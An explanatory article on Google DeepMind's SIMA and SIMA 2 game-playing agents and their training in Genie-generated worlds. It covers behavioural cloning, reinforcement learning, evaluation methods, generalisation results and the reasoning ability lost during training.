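# SIMA: DeepMind's game-playing agents and their self-improvement in generated worlds

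## What are SIMA and Genie, and what does self-improvement mean here?

SIMA and Genie are research projects at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. SIMA, short for Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent, is a series of programs that follow instructions in 3D video games. When a person types "gather wood", for example, the program tries to do it by pressing keys and moving the mouse based on the picture on the screen. Genie is a series of models that generate 3D worlds. A person types a description of a place, and the model generates it frame by frame as the person, or a program such as SIMA, moves through it. In a 2025 experiment, Google DeepMind trained the second version of SIMA inside worlds generated by the third version of Genie.

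*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), the technical report on the agent's second version, calls the training method self-improvement. The agent attempts tasks, its attempts receive scores, and it trains on the scored attempts, with no new recordings of people playing. Gemini, Google's family of large AI models, supplies both the task and an estimate of the reward, according to a caption in Google DeepMind's earlier announcement, also titled *SIMA 2* (2025). The announcement also contains the phrase "self-directed play", which encourages the common mistake that SIMA 2 sets its own tasks and marks its own work.

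The SIMA Team describes three models in the loop: a task setter that proposes instructions, the agent that carries them out, and a reward model that scores a video of each attempt. All three come from the Gemini family, so, loosely speaking, Gemini is training Gemini. But they are separate models, and the agent is the only one the team describes retraining. The task setter itself did not change, but its proposals shifted as the agent got better at some skills and stayed poor at others, because it received the agent's results as input.

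### The basic terms, with one example

If SIMA is told to "gather wood" in a survival game, the game is the environment and SIMA is the agent, the system that observes the environment and chooses actions in it. According to Google DeepMind's announcement of the first version, *A generalist AI agent for 3D virtual environments* (2024), the agent needs only the images on the screen and the user's instruction, with no access to the game's source code and no special programming interface. It acts through a keyboard and mouse, as a person would. The game keeps running while the agent computes its next move. Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University who did not work on the project, called playing in real time from visual input alone "hard mode" in NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*.

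The policy is the part of the agent that maps its observations and instruction to actions. If a tree is ten steps ahead and the instruction is "gather wood", a good policy gives a high probability to the key for walking forward. Once the tree is in reach, the policy should favor the mouse button that swings the axe. If the instruction changes to "go to the campfire", the same picture should lead to different actions. This is harder to test than it sounds, because if chopping the tree is the only sensible thing to do in a scene, an agent may chop it without having used the instruction. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024), the report on the first SIMA, illustrates this with a carrot, a knife and a cutting board, and recommends testing several instructions from a single starting point.

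A trajectory records the frames the agent saw and the actions it took during one attempt. For example, a forty-second trajectory might show the agent walking to a tree, swinging an axe and picking up a log, or just walking into a rock. Both can serve as training data if something marks which attempt was better.

There are two main ways to train a policy for a game like this. The first, behavioural cloning, trains it to copy recorded human play. People play the game, and the developers record the screen, the keys and the instruction that goes with each stretch of play. If *o* is the recent frames, *g* is the instruction and *a* is the action the human took, training adjusts the policy π to increase the sum of log π(*a* | *o*, *g*) over all the recorded moments. This makes the policy more likely to press the key that the human pressed at each moment. Abi Raad and colleagues trained the first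 SIMA mainly in this way.

Cloning is convenient because it needs no measure of success, but a policy that presses nearly the same keys as people did can still fail to get the wood. An agent that stops a little to the left of the trunk will miss it, and the recordings may hold few examples of anyone recovering from that position. Abi Raad and colleagues measured how well their agents predicted human actions in held-out recordings. Beyond the most basic skills, prediction accuracy correlated at most weakly with performance in the game.

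Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to obtain more reward, a number that measures how well an attempt went. For the task "gather wood", the reward might be 1 if the agent has wood in its bag before time runs out and 0 otherwise. The agent makes many attempts, and training makes the actions in the successful ones more likely, so the average reward rises over future attempts. No human has to demonstrate the task, and the agent can in principle become better than the people it first copied.

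Learning by trial and error takes many attempts. An agent that starts by pressing random keys would almost never fell a tree, so it would almost never receive a reward to learn from. Commercial games make this worse because, as Abi Raad and colleagues explain, each running copy needs a graphics processor, which rules out the hundreds or thousands of parallel copies that reinforcement learning researchers often use. It therefore makes sense to begin with cloning and turn to trial and error once the agent can already find a tree, which is the order Google DeepMind followed in training SIMA 2.

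A held-out environment is a game or world that the developers keep out of the agent's training to test whether its skills carry over. Gathering wood from a new starting point in a familiar game is a mild test, since the menus and the look of the trees stay the same. The SIMA Team therefore kept some games out of training altogether. The most important for this subject is ASKA, a Viking survival game that first went on sale, unfinished, in June 2024. Its players gather resources and build things, much as in several of the training games, but the graphics, menus and rules are different.

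Once SIMA 2 had trained on its own attempts in ASKA, the game was no longer held out for that version of the agent. A higher score there was evidence of learning in ASKA rather than generalisation to unfamiliar games. In the Genie 3 experiment, the team trained the agent on urban worlds and tested it on natural landscapes, which were still held out.

### Why an open-world game supplies no reward

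Older research on game-playing agents could often take its reward from the game, such as the score in an Atari game or the result of a StarCraft match. In an open-world survival game, players decide what to do, and the developers had no reason to make the game signal success for every instruction somebody might type. Abi Raad and colleagues write that commercial games "are not designed to report on the completion of arbitrary language tasks".

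"Gather wood" is relatively easy to check because the game must count the player's wood to apply its crafting rules. In research environments, developers can read this count to check whether the agent succeeded, and the SIMA Team gives "Gather wood" as an example of a task that internal game state can confirm. Commercial games generally don't expose this state, but some display a message when the player picks something up. For the Viking game Valheim, Abi Raad and colleagues used software that reads on-screen text to check tasks such as collecting wood. A reward that comes from a fixed check on game state or on-screen text is a verifiable reward.

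Another instruction from the same report is "make a pile of rocks to mark this spot". The game shows no counter or message when the agent succeeds, but a person watching the video could tell at once. For tasks like this, the researchers therefore relied on people, typically collecting five ratings per video. This works for evaluation, but it is slow and expensive, which makes it hard to use for training, where every one of a very large number of attempts needs a score.

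Generated worlds make the shortage more severe. They have no game engine tracking an inventory, so there isn't even a hidden wood count to read. The world model doesn't judge whether the agent has succeeded either. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) explain in *Genie 3* that the model has no information about the agent's goal and only simulates what follows from the agent's actions.

The SIMA Team believes that reinforcement learning research had until recently sidestepped two questions that can't be avoided in open worlds: what the agent should try to do, and how to measure its progress. SIMA 2 addresses the first with a task setter and the second with a reward model. But the reward is then one model's estimate from a video, which can be wrong in ways that a count of logs can't.

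### From the first SIMA to Genie 4

Google DeepMind announced the first SIMA on 13 March 2024. DeepMind had worked with eight game studios on nine games. It trained the agent on tasks that take about ten seconds and evaluated it on 600 basic skills, such as turning left or climbing a ladder. DeepMind also introduced the first two versions of Genie in 2024.

Genie 3, released on 5 August 2025, was the first Genie model whose worlds a user could move through in real time. Parker-Holder and Fruchter also placed a recent SIMA agent in these worlds and gave it goals. They presented this as a check that such worlds would suit future agent training, and did not report that the agent learned. SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind announced on 13 November 2025 and described in the technical report that December, did learn in generated worlds.

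The SIMA Team calls its Genie 3 experiment the first preliminary working example of an agent learning inside a universal world model, meaning one that can generate any kind of environment. Whether Genie 3 is universal is debatable. Agents had trained inside learned simulations well before 2025, but each of those simulations covered a limited set of environments. The experiment was new because the agent trained in a model that generates a new world from a text description.

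Both lines of work continued in 2026. On 29 January, Google gave its AI Ultra subscribers in the United States access to a prototype for creating and exploring generated worlds (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026, *Project Genie*). In May, DeepMind was running an offline copy of EVE Online to study long-term planning, memory and continuous learning, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind takes a stake in EVE Online studio*. The Indian Express dates the release of Genie 4, a research preview for a small number of testers, to 27 October.

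Genie 4 has not yet added to the evidence on SIMA. Google DeepMind's web page for the model lists worlds where agents like SIMA can learn new skills as a future application. In early November 2026, Google DeepMind's home page still introduced SIMA through the SIMA 2 announcement. The published results on a SIMA agent learning in a generated world therefore appear to be those from December 2025.

### Three things that people call self-improvement

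In the most modest sense, a model improves itself when it trains on its own attempts. People write a list of tasks, such as "gather wood". The agent tries each task, a separate judge scores the attempts, the developers retrain the agent on the scored attempts, and the new version tries again. The agent gets better at these tasks, but the list doesn't change. The SIMA Team ran this version in ASKA with a fixed set of human-supplied tasks. Its Genie 3 experiment appears to be the same kind, since the team describes attempts, scores and retraining on a set of training tasks and does not mention a task setter for that run.

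A more ambitious system also receives new tasks automatically. Once the agent can gather wood reliably, for example, its next instruction might be to craft something from the wood. The SIMA Team also did this in ASKA, where the Gemini task setter chose instructions as play went on. People still guided the choice by prompting the task setter to concentrate on skills that matter for progress in the game, but the agent could practise new tasks without anyone adding them to a list.

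Recursive self-improvement, by contrast, means AI improving the process that makes AI, so that each gain helps produce the next. For example, a system might devise a better training method for its successor, which could then use its greater ability to devise an even better one. SIMA 2 did not do this. Researchers at Google DeepMind designed its training method and wrote the rubric for its reward model. The training made the agent better at playing games, but an agent that gets better at gathering wood does not get better at either of those tasks.

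Each claim requires different evidence. For the first, it is enough that reliable scores rise on a fixed list of tasks. The second requires evidence of skills that nobody put on a list. The third requires evidence that AI systems are contributing to AI development in a way that speeds up or improves the next round of it, and no score in ASKA is direct evidence of that.

From one version of SIMA 2 to the next, the agent becomes better trained and the stock of scored attempts grows, but the procedure that turns those attempts into a new agent remains the one the researchers wrote at the start. The announcement can blur this distinction because Google DeepMind wrote that SIMA 2's own experience data can train "the next, even more capable version of the agent", which sounds recursive.

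## How did the first SIMA learn to follow instructions in many games?

The first SIMA learned by copying people. Its developers recorded humans playing a range of games, attached written instructions to the recordings and used behavioural cloning to train a single agent on all of them. The agent did not learn from its own play, and no model proposed tasks or scored attempts for training. SIMA 2 later reused the screen-and-keyboard interface, both methods of recording people and much of the testing.

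### One interface for every game

In the talk *Modern Video Games as a Testbed for Developing Generalist AI Agents*, Marino (2024), one of SIMA's developers, describes how game research moved from Atari to Dota 2 and StarCraft II in the late 2010s. The games grew more complex, but each agent largely played one game, using actions designed for that game, with the single task of winning.

Abi Raad and colleagues wanted one agent that could take instructions in any 3D world, so they had it play as a person does, using the images on the screen and a keyboard and mouse. SIMA has to find the nearest tree in the picture, whereas an agent with access to the game's internal state could look up the tree's position. This makes learning harder, but researchers can connect SIMA to a new game without designing new inputs and controls. Because people play with the same keys and mouse, their recorded actions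 can serve directly as training examples.

The games don't pause while the agent computes, so an action that suited the last frame may arrive too late. During cloning, Abi Raad and colleagues therefore had the agent predict actions offset in time from the frame it saw, and they kept the same offset when the agent played.

The team used nine commercial games in partnership with their developers, and its report describes seven of them. The player controls a goat in Goat Simulator 3, digs for gold in Hydroneer, explores planets in No Man's Sky, builds factories in Satisfactory, plans heists in Teardown and does odd jobs for money in Wobbly Life. The seventh game is Valheim. The team passed over some scientifically interesting games because they were too violent.

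Alongside these games, the team used four research environments. Playhouse is a simulated house where the agent can cook or paint, ProcTHOR generates rooms such as offices and libraries, and WorldLab has simple physical mechanisms such as sensors and doors. In the fourth, Construction Lab, which the team built for this project, the agent makes things from connecting blocks. The commercial games have more objects and more varied scenery, but researchers can set up a research environment exactly as they want.

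### Two ways of recording people

For some of the training data, Google DeepMind had people play however they liked, then rewatch their play and write instructions that would have led to what they did. This method produces varied and natural play, but the SIMA Team later pointed out that instructions written afterward are not causally tied to what the player intended.

Suppose a player heads for a campfire because night is falling, picks up a stone on the way, and later labels the whole stretch "pick up a stone". Most of the key presses had nothing to do with the stone, but behavioral cloning will still train the agent to walk towards campfires when somebody asks for a stone. Even an accurate label teaches the agent little about language when it can predict the player's actions from the picture alone.

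The other method uses two people. The setter watches the game and gives instructions, and the solver controls the character. The instruction comes before the actions and prompts them. While the solver stands in front of a tree, the setter might say "go back to the campfire", and an agent that ignores the words will predict the wrong keys. For SIMA, the two people shared one view of the game so that these recordings would match the single-player ones.

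The method comes from earlier work at DeepMind. For *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), the company's Interactive Agents Group put pairs of people in a virtual playroom full of toys and furniture. One of them, the setter, received a prompt such as "Ask the other player to bring you one or more objects", looked around the room and typed their own instruction. The prompts let the researchers control which skills appeared in the data, and the setters' own instructions made it varied. The group collected 610,608 of these episodes, which contained 320,144 different setter utterances.

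In one episode, a setter who was looking at a red toy aeroplane asked the solver to lift "the object next to the magenta table". The solver found a blue keyboard beside the table and lifted that, and the researchers counted the episode as a success. The recording therefore pairs the instruction with a reasonable reading of it, even though the setter probably meant the aeroplane. That seems right for training an agent, which also has only the words and the scene to go on.

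The Interactive Agents Group considered having people judge the agent's attempts, but it began with imitation because an untrained agent succeeds too rarely. A judge might, for example, have to watch about 1,000 attempts to see one success.

### From pictures and words to key presses

SIMA combined two existing vision models with parts that its developers trained from scratch. One, SPARC, had learned to match fine details of images with text, which helps an agent pick out the object that an instruction names. The other, Phenaki, had learned to predict video. Abi Raad and colleagues found in early experiments that the two models complemented each other.

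SIMA used only Phenaki's internal representation of the frames, not its ability to generate video, so it did not use Phenaki to predict what would happen next. In *GATS*, Żołna, Cabi and colleagues (2024) explain how this can work. Phenaki turns a stretch of video into a grid of codes, hides some of them and learns to fill in the missing ones. To do that well, it has to represent what is in the scene and how it is changing. Żołna and colleagues stopped hiding codes and passed these representations to an agent. SIMA's developers thank them for helping to build Phenaki into SIMA.

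Their experiments also suggest that a video model may need extra training on the world where the agent will act. In one test, the agent controlled a simulated robot arm that pushes coloured blocks around a table. It succeeded 24.2% of the time using representations from an unmodified Phenaki, and 74.8% of the time after Phenaki was trained on video from that environment. Part of the gap arose because the agent gave Phenaki shorter clips than it was originally trained on. SIMA's developers also trained both vision models further on their own game data, which later complicated one of their main results.

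The rest of the agent combined the two models' output with the instruction and a memory. The memory was a Transformer-XL, a neural network that keeps its internal states from earlier moments and can refer back to them. A final policy network produced eight keyboard-and-mouse actions at a time. During training, the agent also had to predict whether it had reached its goal.

The part that processed the instruction was one of those trained from scratch. The SIMA Team later acknowledged that this limited the agent to the vocabulary of the annotated recordings. If the players had always written "wood", for example, the agent could not have learned that "timber" meant the same thing.

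Because SIMA trained mainly on tasks that took less than about ten seconds, someone who wanted a campfire would have to tell the agent to go to a tree, chop it down, pick up the wood and so on. The agent could reuse these short skills in other games, but the person giving the instructions had to do the planning.

### Making the instruction count

An agent trained on human play learns players' habits as well as their skills. In *STEVE-1*, Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) found that an agent for Minecraft, a game about gathering and building with blocks, often ignored its goal and did what players usually do. They corrected this with a technique called classifier-free guidance, which SIMA's developers also adopted.

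The technique comes from image generation, where Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, used it to make pictures fit a requested category more closely. During training, the developers occasionally remove the instruction, so that the same network learns to act both with and without one. Lifshitz and colleagues did this 10% of the time, and Żołna and colleagues 2%. When the agent plays, it computes its preferences both ways. The difference between the two is the effect of the words, and guidance adds more of it:

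π_CFG = π(image, language) + λ [π(image, language) − π(image, ·)]

The dot stands for the missing instruction, and λ sets the strength of the guidance. The calculation uses logits, the raw scores that a network gives to each action. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

Suppose an agent in a corridor is told "turn left" and can choose only "left" or "forward". Most people in the recordings walk straight in such corridors, so "forward" has a high logit even without an instruction. The numbers in this example are invented.

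| Action | Logit with instruction | Logit without instruction | Guided logit at λ = 1 | Probability before guidance | Probability after guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 + (2.0 − 1.0) = 3.0 | 50% | 82% |
| Forward | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 + (2.0 − 2.5) = 1.5 | 50% | 18% |

Without an instruction, the agent would turn left 18% of the time. The instruction "turn left" would raise this to 50%. Guidance would increase it further, to 82% at λ = 1 or 68% at λ = 0.5, the value that Żołna and colleagues used.

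Guidance helps when the network has learned what an instruction means but the instruction has too little influence on the agent's actions. It adds no new knowledge, so if the network has learned the wrong meaning, a larger λ will make the agent act on that meaning more often.

SIMA seems to have been in that position. Abi Raad and colleagues found that in three of the research environments, the agent did noticeably worse without guidance, though still significantly better than an agent that never received language. Żołna and colleagues' two main agents also did better with guidance on the block-pushing task, where their success rates rose from 83.2% to 89.0% and from 73.6% to 76.8%.

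### Three ways to judge success

Each test task had a saved starting point, an instruction and a way to decide whether the agent had succeeded. In the research environments, software could check for success using data from the simulation itself, which researchers call the ground truth. Marino gives the example of checking whether a marker's height is above zero. This method is fast and very reliable, and it made strict tests possible. Many scenes contained distracting objects, and the agent failed at once if it touched the wrong one. Other tests interrupted the agent halfway through a task with a new instruction to see whether it would switch. But for an instruction such as "see if you can jump over this chasm", the simulation may not record anything that shows whether the agent succeeded.

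Commercial games generally keep their internal state hidden, so Abi Raad and colleagues used on-screen text to judge whether the agent had completed a task. They did this mainly in Valheim and No Man's Sky, since other games show much less text. The method misses anything that doesn't produce text on the screen. It can also count an accident as a success, because a message may appear while the agent is acting aimlessly. The SIMA Team later required the text to stay on the screen for several seconds in tasks where this made sense, one of several changes that made the tests harder and lowered the first SIMA's scores.

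Human judges can assess almost anything visible in a video. SIMA's judges had each played the game for at least 16 hours, and the researchers told them to be strict, marking a task as failed if the agent did something irrelevant before completing it. Human judging is slow and expensive, though. Judges also disagree about ambiguous tasks, so even an agent that plays perfectly may be unable to get a perfect score.

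Because the methods differ, raw scores from Playhouse and Satisfactory cannot be compared directly. Most of the main results avoid this problem by comparing agents within the same environment.

### What the tests found

Abi Raad and colleagues tested SIMA on 1,485 tasks in seven environments: Playhouse, WorldLab, Construction Lab, Goat Simulator 3, No Man's Sky, Satisfactory and Valheim. It did best in Playhouse and WorldLab, which are relatively simple. Combat, tool use and building were among the harder skills, and Marino suspected that the agent struggled with tasks that needed precise control.

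To find out whether training on many games helped, the team trained a specialist agent for each environment, using only the recordings from that environment. SIMA's scores were on average 67% higher than the specialists'. This is a relative difference, so if a specialist succeeded on 30% of tasks, a score 67% higher would be about 50%. SIMA was significantly better in all seven environments, which is good evidence that recordings from one game can help an agent in another.

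The size of the advantage is less certain. In WorldLab, some of the recordings came from older versions of the environment, which may have worsened the specialist's performance and exaggerated SIMA's advantage. But in Goat Simulator 3, the researchers deliberately favoured the specialist. They had relatively few recordings of the game, so they tested the specialist at several points in its training and kept the best result.

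DeepMind also tested an agent with one vision model trained from scratch in place of the two pretrained ones. It performed clearly worse overall, but in three of the seven environments the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

The zero-shot test measured how well an agent could act in a game it had never practised. For each environment, the team trained an agent on all the others and then tested it there. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, these agents did nearly as well on average as the specialists. An agent new to a game could go down a hill or grab an object of a given colour, because these actions work much the same way across games, and most games use the left mouse button to interact. The specialists were better at skills specific to their own game.

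Some of these games were also not entirely unseen. The zero-shot agents had never acted in the games they were tested on, but they all used the same vision models as SIMA, and those models had trained on images from several of the games.

Goat Simulator 3 is the exception, since neither vision model had trained on it. The zero-shot agent performed about as well there as the specialist, so familiar images can't explain the whole result. But this was also the game with few recordings, which probably made its specialist easier to match. Especially strong results in WorldLab also raise the zero-shot agents' average. Many of the tasks there call for general skills, and the software has much in common with the other research environments. The team also trained each comparison agent only once, but trained SIMA three times. The tests support the claim that basic skills carry over to new games, but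 they are weaker evidence that an agent can do almost as well in a new game as one trained on it.

Another agent received no language in training or in the tests. It behaved sensibly but aimlessly, for example gathering resources when the instruction was to walk somewhere. It did far worse than SIMA, which confirms that SIMA was using its instructions and that an agent could not complete most of the tasks by habit alone.

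To compare SIMA with people, the researchers chose a separate set of tasks in No Man's Sky. Experienced players succeeded on 60% of them, SIMA on 34% and the agent without language on 11%. The judges did not know that some of the videos showed humans, and they applied the same strict rules to everyone. One player who was told to "recharge the mining beam" failed after opening the starship menu first.

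## What changed when SIMA 2 was built on Gemini?

The first SIMA could turn a short instruction into a few seconds of play, but it couldn't answer a question, make a plan or understand words that were missing from its training recordings. SIMA 2 still sees only the screen and acts through a keyboard and mouse, but it uses a Gemini model to turn what it sees into actions. That model already understood text and images, and Google DeepMind trained it further to act in games. Researchers call such a system a vision-language-action model, a term that comes from robotics.

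### How Google DeepMind trained it

The SIMA Team trained SIMA 2 from a checkpoint, or saved copy, of Gemini Flash-Lite. Gemini Pro generally reasons better, but the team chose Flash-Lite because it is faster and the games keep running while the agent computes.

A language model produces text, so SIMA 2 writes its actions as text in a fixed format, and an ordinary program translates them into input for the game. The actions cover 96 keyboard keys, as well as mouse clicks and movements.

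Lumine, a similar agent from the Chinese company ByteDance, shows what such text can look like. *Lumine* (Tan, Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that gives numbers for the mouse, then lists the keys to hold during six consecutive moments, which together last a fifth of a second. To reach a treasure chest on the right, the model writes a mouse movement of 92 units, then Shift and W to dash forward, and F to open the chest. Tan and colleagues argue that language models have already learned something about what these keys mean, and that a new set of action codes would not use that knowledge.

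Because SIMA 2 writes its actions as text, it can also produce actions, a message to the user, internal reasoning, or a mixture of these at each step. Its earlier reasoning and messages stay in its input along with the recent frames, so they can affect what it does several seconds later.

The first stage of training was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example outputs. Most of the gameplay examples came from people, so this stage was largely behavioural cloning. The SIMA Team cut the recordings into short clips, each with one instruction, and filtered out poor-quality play. Gemini models wrote some extra labels.

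The SIMA Team mixed these recordings with ordinary Gemini training data unrelated to games. A model that trains only on key presses can lose abilities it had before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The team found the mixture crucial for keeping Gemini's ability to understand images, hold a conversation and reason.

Recordings of people playing don't show an agent how to think or talk while it acts. A recording of somebody chopping down a tree contains the key presses but not the decision to look for a tree. The team therefore had Gemini Pro add reasoning and dialogue to a relatively small number of good trajectories. They call the result "bridge" data because it connects actions with language.

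The added text had to fit what the agent could see at the time. For example, if a tree comes into view after six seconds, the agent can't comment on it after two. Some of the examples show the agent correcting a mistake or following several instructions in a row. Others include a pause after the task is complete, so that the agent learns to stop.

Gemini Pro wrote a plausible reason for each action in the bridge data, but the player may have had a different one. The first SIMA's after-the-fact labels had the same weakness. In *Game-TARS* (2025), the report on another ByteDance agent, people spoke their thoughts aloud as they played, because the researchers considered it nearly impossible to reconstruct those thoughts afterwards. That takes more human time. The SIMA Team needed only a small set of examples, and it did not compare the two methods.

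The next stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Each task had a saved point in a game, an instruction and a function that checked for success. Contractors explored from random points in the games and suggested things to do there. The team also ran its checking functions over the human recordings to find moments when a player had completed something. If a player collected wood twelve minutes into a recording, for example, a point shortly before that could become the start of a "gather wood" task. The team then removed tasks that a person couldn't finish in the time allowed.

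SIMA 2 was also rewarded for correctly answering questions about what was on the screen and, on some tasks, for following instructions more closely. All of this took place in the training games, which excluded ASKA and Minecraft. It was separate from the self-improvement experiments, in which a Gemini model's judgement replaced the fixed checks.

### Conversation, reasoning and a slower planner

When a user tells SIMA 2 to go to "the house colored like a ripe tomato", it reasons that the user means the red house and walks there. In No Man's Sky, a user asked what some egg-shaped objects were made of. SIMA 2 went up to one, read the text that appeared on the screen and replied that the objects seemed to be plants containing carbon. Gemini alone could have read the text from a screenshot, but someone else would have had to walk up to the object and take the screenshot.

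The agent can also follow instructions in French, German or Mandarin, although its gameplay training was in English. It interpreted an axe emoji followed by a tree emoji as a request to chop down a tree. When a user drew a tree and asked the agent to find one and do something appropriate with it, the agent found a tree and chopped it down. The first SIMA accepted only text instructions and couldn't produce text.

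These examples show that such behaviour is possible, but the SIMA Team gives no success rates, so an agent that understood the tomato instruction once might still fail on a similar one about a lemon.

The team also limited SIMA 2's memory, because a longer history takes more time to process. As an optional remedy, they added a Gemini Pro model that processes the recent video every few steps and gives SIMA 2 an instruction in plain language. Gemini Pro also writes a summary of what has happened so far, which it receives the next time it runs.

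In one demonstration, a user supplied a diagram of how to build a campfire. Gemini Pro worked out the steps from the diagram and kept track of them, while SIMA 2 collected wood and stone, opened the build menu and placed the fire.

In another demonstration, the user told the agent, "From now on, do the opposite of what I tell you". When the user later said "Go right", the agent went left. This required remembering a rule from earlier in the conversation, which SIMA 2 generally doesn't do by itself. The combined system also played a guessing game in which it explored the scene and asked the user questions to identify an object.

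The summary makes long tasks possible, but it also limits them. If Gemini Pro omits a workbench's location from its summary and the relevant video is no longer in view, the system has to find the workbench again. The team has published demonstrations of this arrangement rather than measurements, so it's hard to say how often this happens. The test scores appear to come from SIMA 2 acting without Gemini Pro.

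### Scores in familiar games

Across the training games, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as the first SIMA and came close to the human success rate under the same time limits. Both agents took a harder set of tests than the 2024 set. In some of the new tests, an agent fails if it keeps acting for too long after completing the task, and in others it must complete every instruction in a series to get any credit.

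SIMA 2's improvement was about the same whether people or software judged the attempts. Its reinforcement learning used automatic checks much like those in the tests, so if the agent had mainly learned to pass these checks, its advantage should have been smaller when people judged the videos.

Part of the improvement may still reflect the choice of tests. SIMA 2 learned from the bridge data to stop when it had finished, which some of the new tests reward. The automatic tests also include Space Engineers, a space mining and building game that the team added to the training set after the first SIMA. But SIMA 2 improved in nearly every environment, so neither factor can explain the whole improvement.

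The doubling in performance doesn't measure how much Gemini alone added, because SIMA 2 also had new data and a stage of reinforcement learning, and the team compared the finished agents.

SIMA 2 came close to experienced players on short, timed tasks, but that doesn't mean it could play a whole game as well as they could. The players knew the games well because they had helped record the training data. Still, some tasks allowed as little as three seconds, and people lost time because they weren't ready, the system lagged or the controls were fiddly. They did better with no time limit, and the SIMA Team treats that result as a rough upper bound on performance.

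SIMA 2 came closest to people at interacting with things and managing objects, in tasks such as talking to a character or buying a chair. It was weaker at gathering resources and combat. To hunt a deer in Valheim, a player usually has to crouch, approach from downwind and attack quickly. If the deer runs, the player needs fast reactions and some luck to catch it. People also found combat difficult under the time limits, and their scores rose substantially when the limits were removed.

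The SIMA Team gave the automatic tests to unmodified Gemini models to see how much they could do with no training on game actions. Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2% of the tests and Gemini Pro on 7.0%, even after considerable work on the prompts. Knowing a lot about games evidently isn't enough to play them, since a model may know that trees provide wood and still be unable to steer a character to one.

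This comparison tests whether game skills appear without game training, and they largely did not. It favours SIMA 2 over Gemini, because SIMA 2 had practised in all ten environments. Testing both in a game new to them would better show how much of SIMA 2's skill carries over.

### Scores in unfamiliar games

The team measured generalisation in ASKA and in Minecraft, where it used 50 tasks from the MineDojo collection. These tasks involve fighting, gathering materials and crafting, and each had 15 starting configurations. SIMA 2's success rate was more than ten percentage points higher than the first SIMA's in both games.

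In Minecraft, the first SIMA completed only two kinds of task, collecting dirt and fighting a spider. SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of the 50 categories, including some involving mining coal or fighting zombies. This count is better evidence of range than of reliability, because an agent might complete a task from one starting point and fail from the other 14.

SIMA 2 had never played Minecraft, but Gemini had learned about the game from the many guides, videos and discussions of it on the internet. The SIMA Team chose Minecraft partly to see whether the agent could use this knowledge to play. The result suggests that it could, at least for simple tasks.

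ASKA is a stronger test of performance in an unfamiliar game, because it is much newer and Gemini has probably seen less about it. The first SIMA could do little there beyond opening the map or picking up something right beside it. It had seen campfires in other games but struggled to recognise one in ASKA. SIMA 2 looked around, noticed what might be a campfire in the distance, walked over to check and reported that it had found one.

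For comparison, the team recruited people who had played other video games but never the ones being tested, and gave them written instructions on the controls and basic rules. On their first attempts, these players succeeded on about 32% of 25 ASKA tasks and about 19% of 16 MineDojo tasks. The SIMA Team suggests that SIMA 2's initial ability to generalise is approaching that of a person in the same position.

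The team also warns against reading too much into this comparison. People more often ran out of time, while the agents failed because they explored badly. A slow player who knew what to do could therefore score about the same as one who wandered in the wrong direction.

The researchers used first attempts because people learned the controls and the layout of the world within two or three tasks and were then no longer beginners. This makes the starting points comparable, but it also calls for caution because it leaves out an important human advantage, the ability to learn quickly while playing. SIMA 2 can remember a little of what has just happened, but its underlying model doesn't change as it plays.

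SIMA 2 also tried The Gunk, a story-driven adventure about cleaning up a planet with a suction tool. None of the training games had a tool like it. When the words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" appeared on the screen, the agent worked out that it should hold down the left mouse button. It got through the first 15 to 20 minutes, but a person chose its instructions along the way. This shows that it can use an unfamiliar tool, but not that it could have planned the same progress alone. The team also found that SIMA 2 could walk to named places in photorealistic worlds generated by Genie 3.

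DeepMind's researchers showed reporters some of SIMA 2's abilities in a series of controlled tests, according to eWeek's *Google DeepMind’s SIMA 2 Brings Gemini Into 3D Games*. A demonstration like this can confirm that the agent works, but it doesn't replace tests in which outside researchers choose the games and count the failures.

### What Gemini lost

Learning to play made the model worse at other things. The SIMA Team measured this on LiveCodeBench (programming), AIME (a mathematics competition for American school students) and GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions). The table shows the change from the original Gemini model after fine-tuning alone, and after both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

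| Test | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| AIME (mathematics) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

These are relative changes. If the original model solved 60% of the mathematics problems, a made-up figure, it would solve about 45% after fine-tuning and about 51% after reinforcement learning.

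After fine-tuning, the model's mathematics score was down by a quarter, and its science score ended up almost a fifth lower. The SIMA Team calls the reductions in these two subjects "modest", which is hard to accept. The word fits the 4.0% loss in programming better, but that loss more than doubled during reinforcement learning.

The 19.5% relative drop in the GPQA science score may understate the loss, because guessing on the benchmark's four-choice questions gives a score of about 25%. If the original model scored 65%, the drop would bring it to about 52%, and its lead over guessing would shrink by nearly a third, from 40 points to 27.

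The team writes that reinforcement learning caused no significant further decline. Performance in mathematics partly recovered, but it got worse in programming and science. Without margins of error, it's difficult to tell which of these changes are due to chance.

SIMA 2 kept most of its score on all three tests, but it lost some reasoning ability, so the claim that it acts "without sacrificing the reasoning capabilities of its foundation" is too strong. The loss could have been much worse, since other researchers have found that training a model only on actions can destroy its ability to hold a conversation. A game-playing agent also doesn't need competition mathematics for tasks such as building a campfire, and the tests don't directly measure the kind of reasoning that it needs in a game.

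### Remaining weaknesses and rival agents

The SIMA Team lists four main weaknesses in SIMA 2. It struggles with long tasks that need many steps of reasoning, has a short memory, and has trouble with precise control and with understanding complicated 3D scenes. Other game-playing agents have made more progress on some of these problems, though usually under different conditions.

Lumine is the closest comparison, and its report is dated 13 November 2025, the same day as the SIMA 2 announcement. Like SIMA 2, it plays in real time from the screen with a keyboard and mouse. Tan and colleagues built it from Qwen2-VL, an openly available model, and trained it on one game, the fantasy adventure Genshin Impact. They used 1,731 hours of human play, then 200 hours with instructions and 15 hours with written reasoning.

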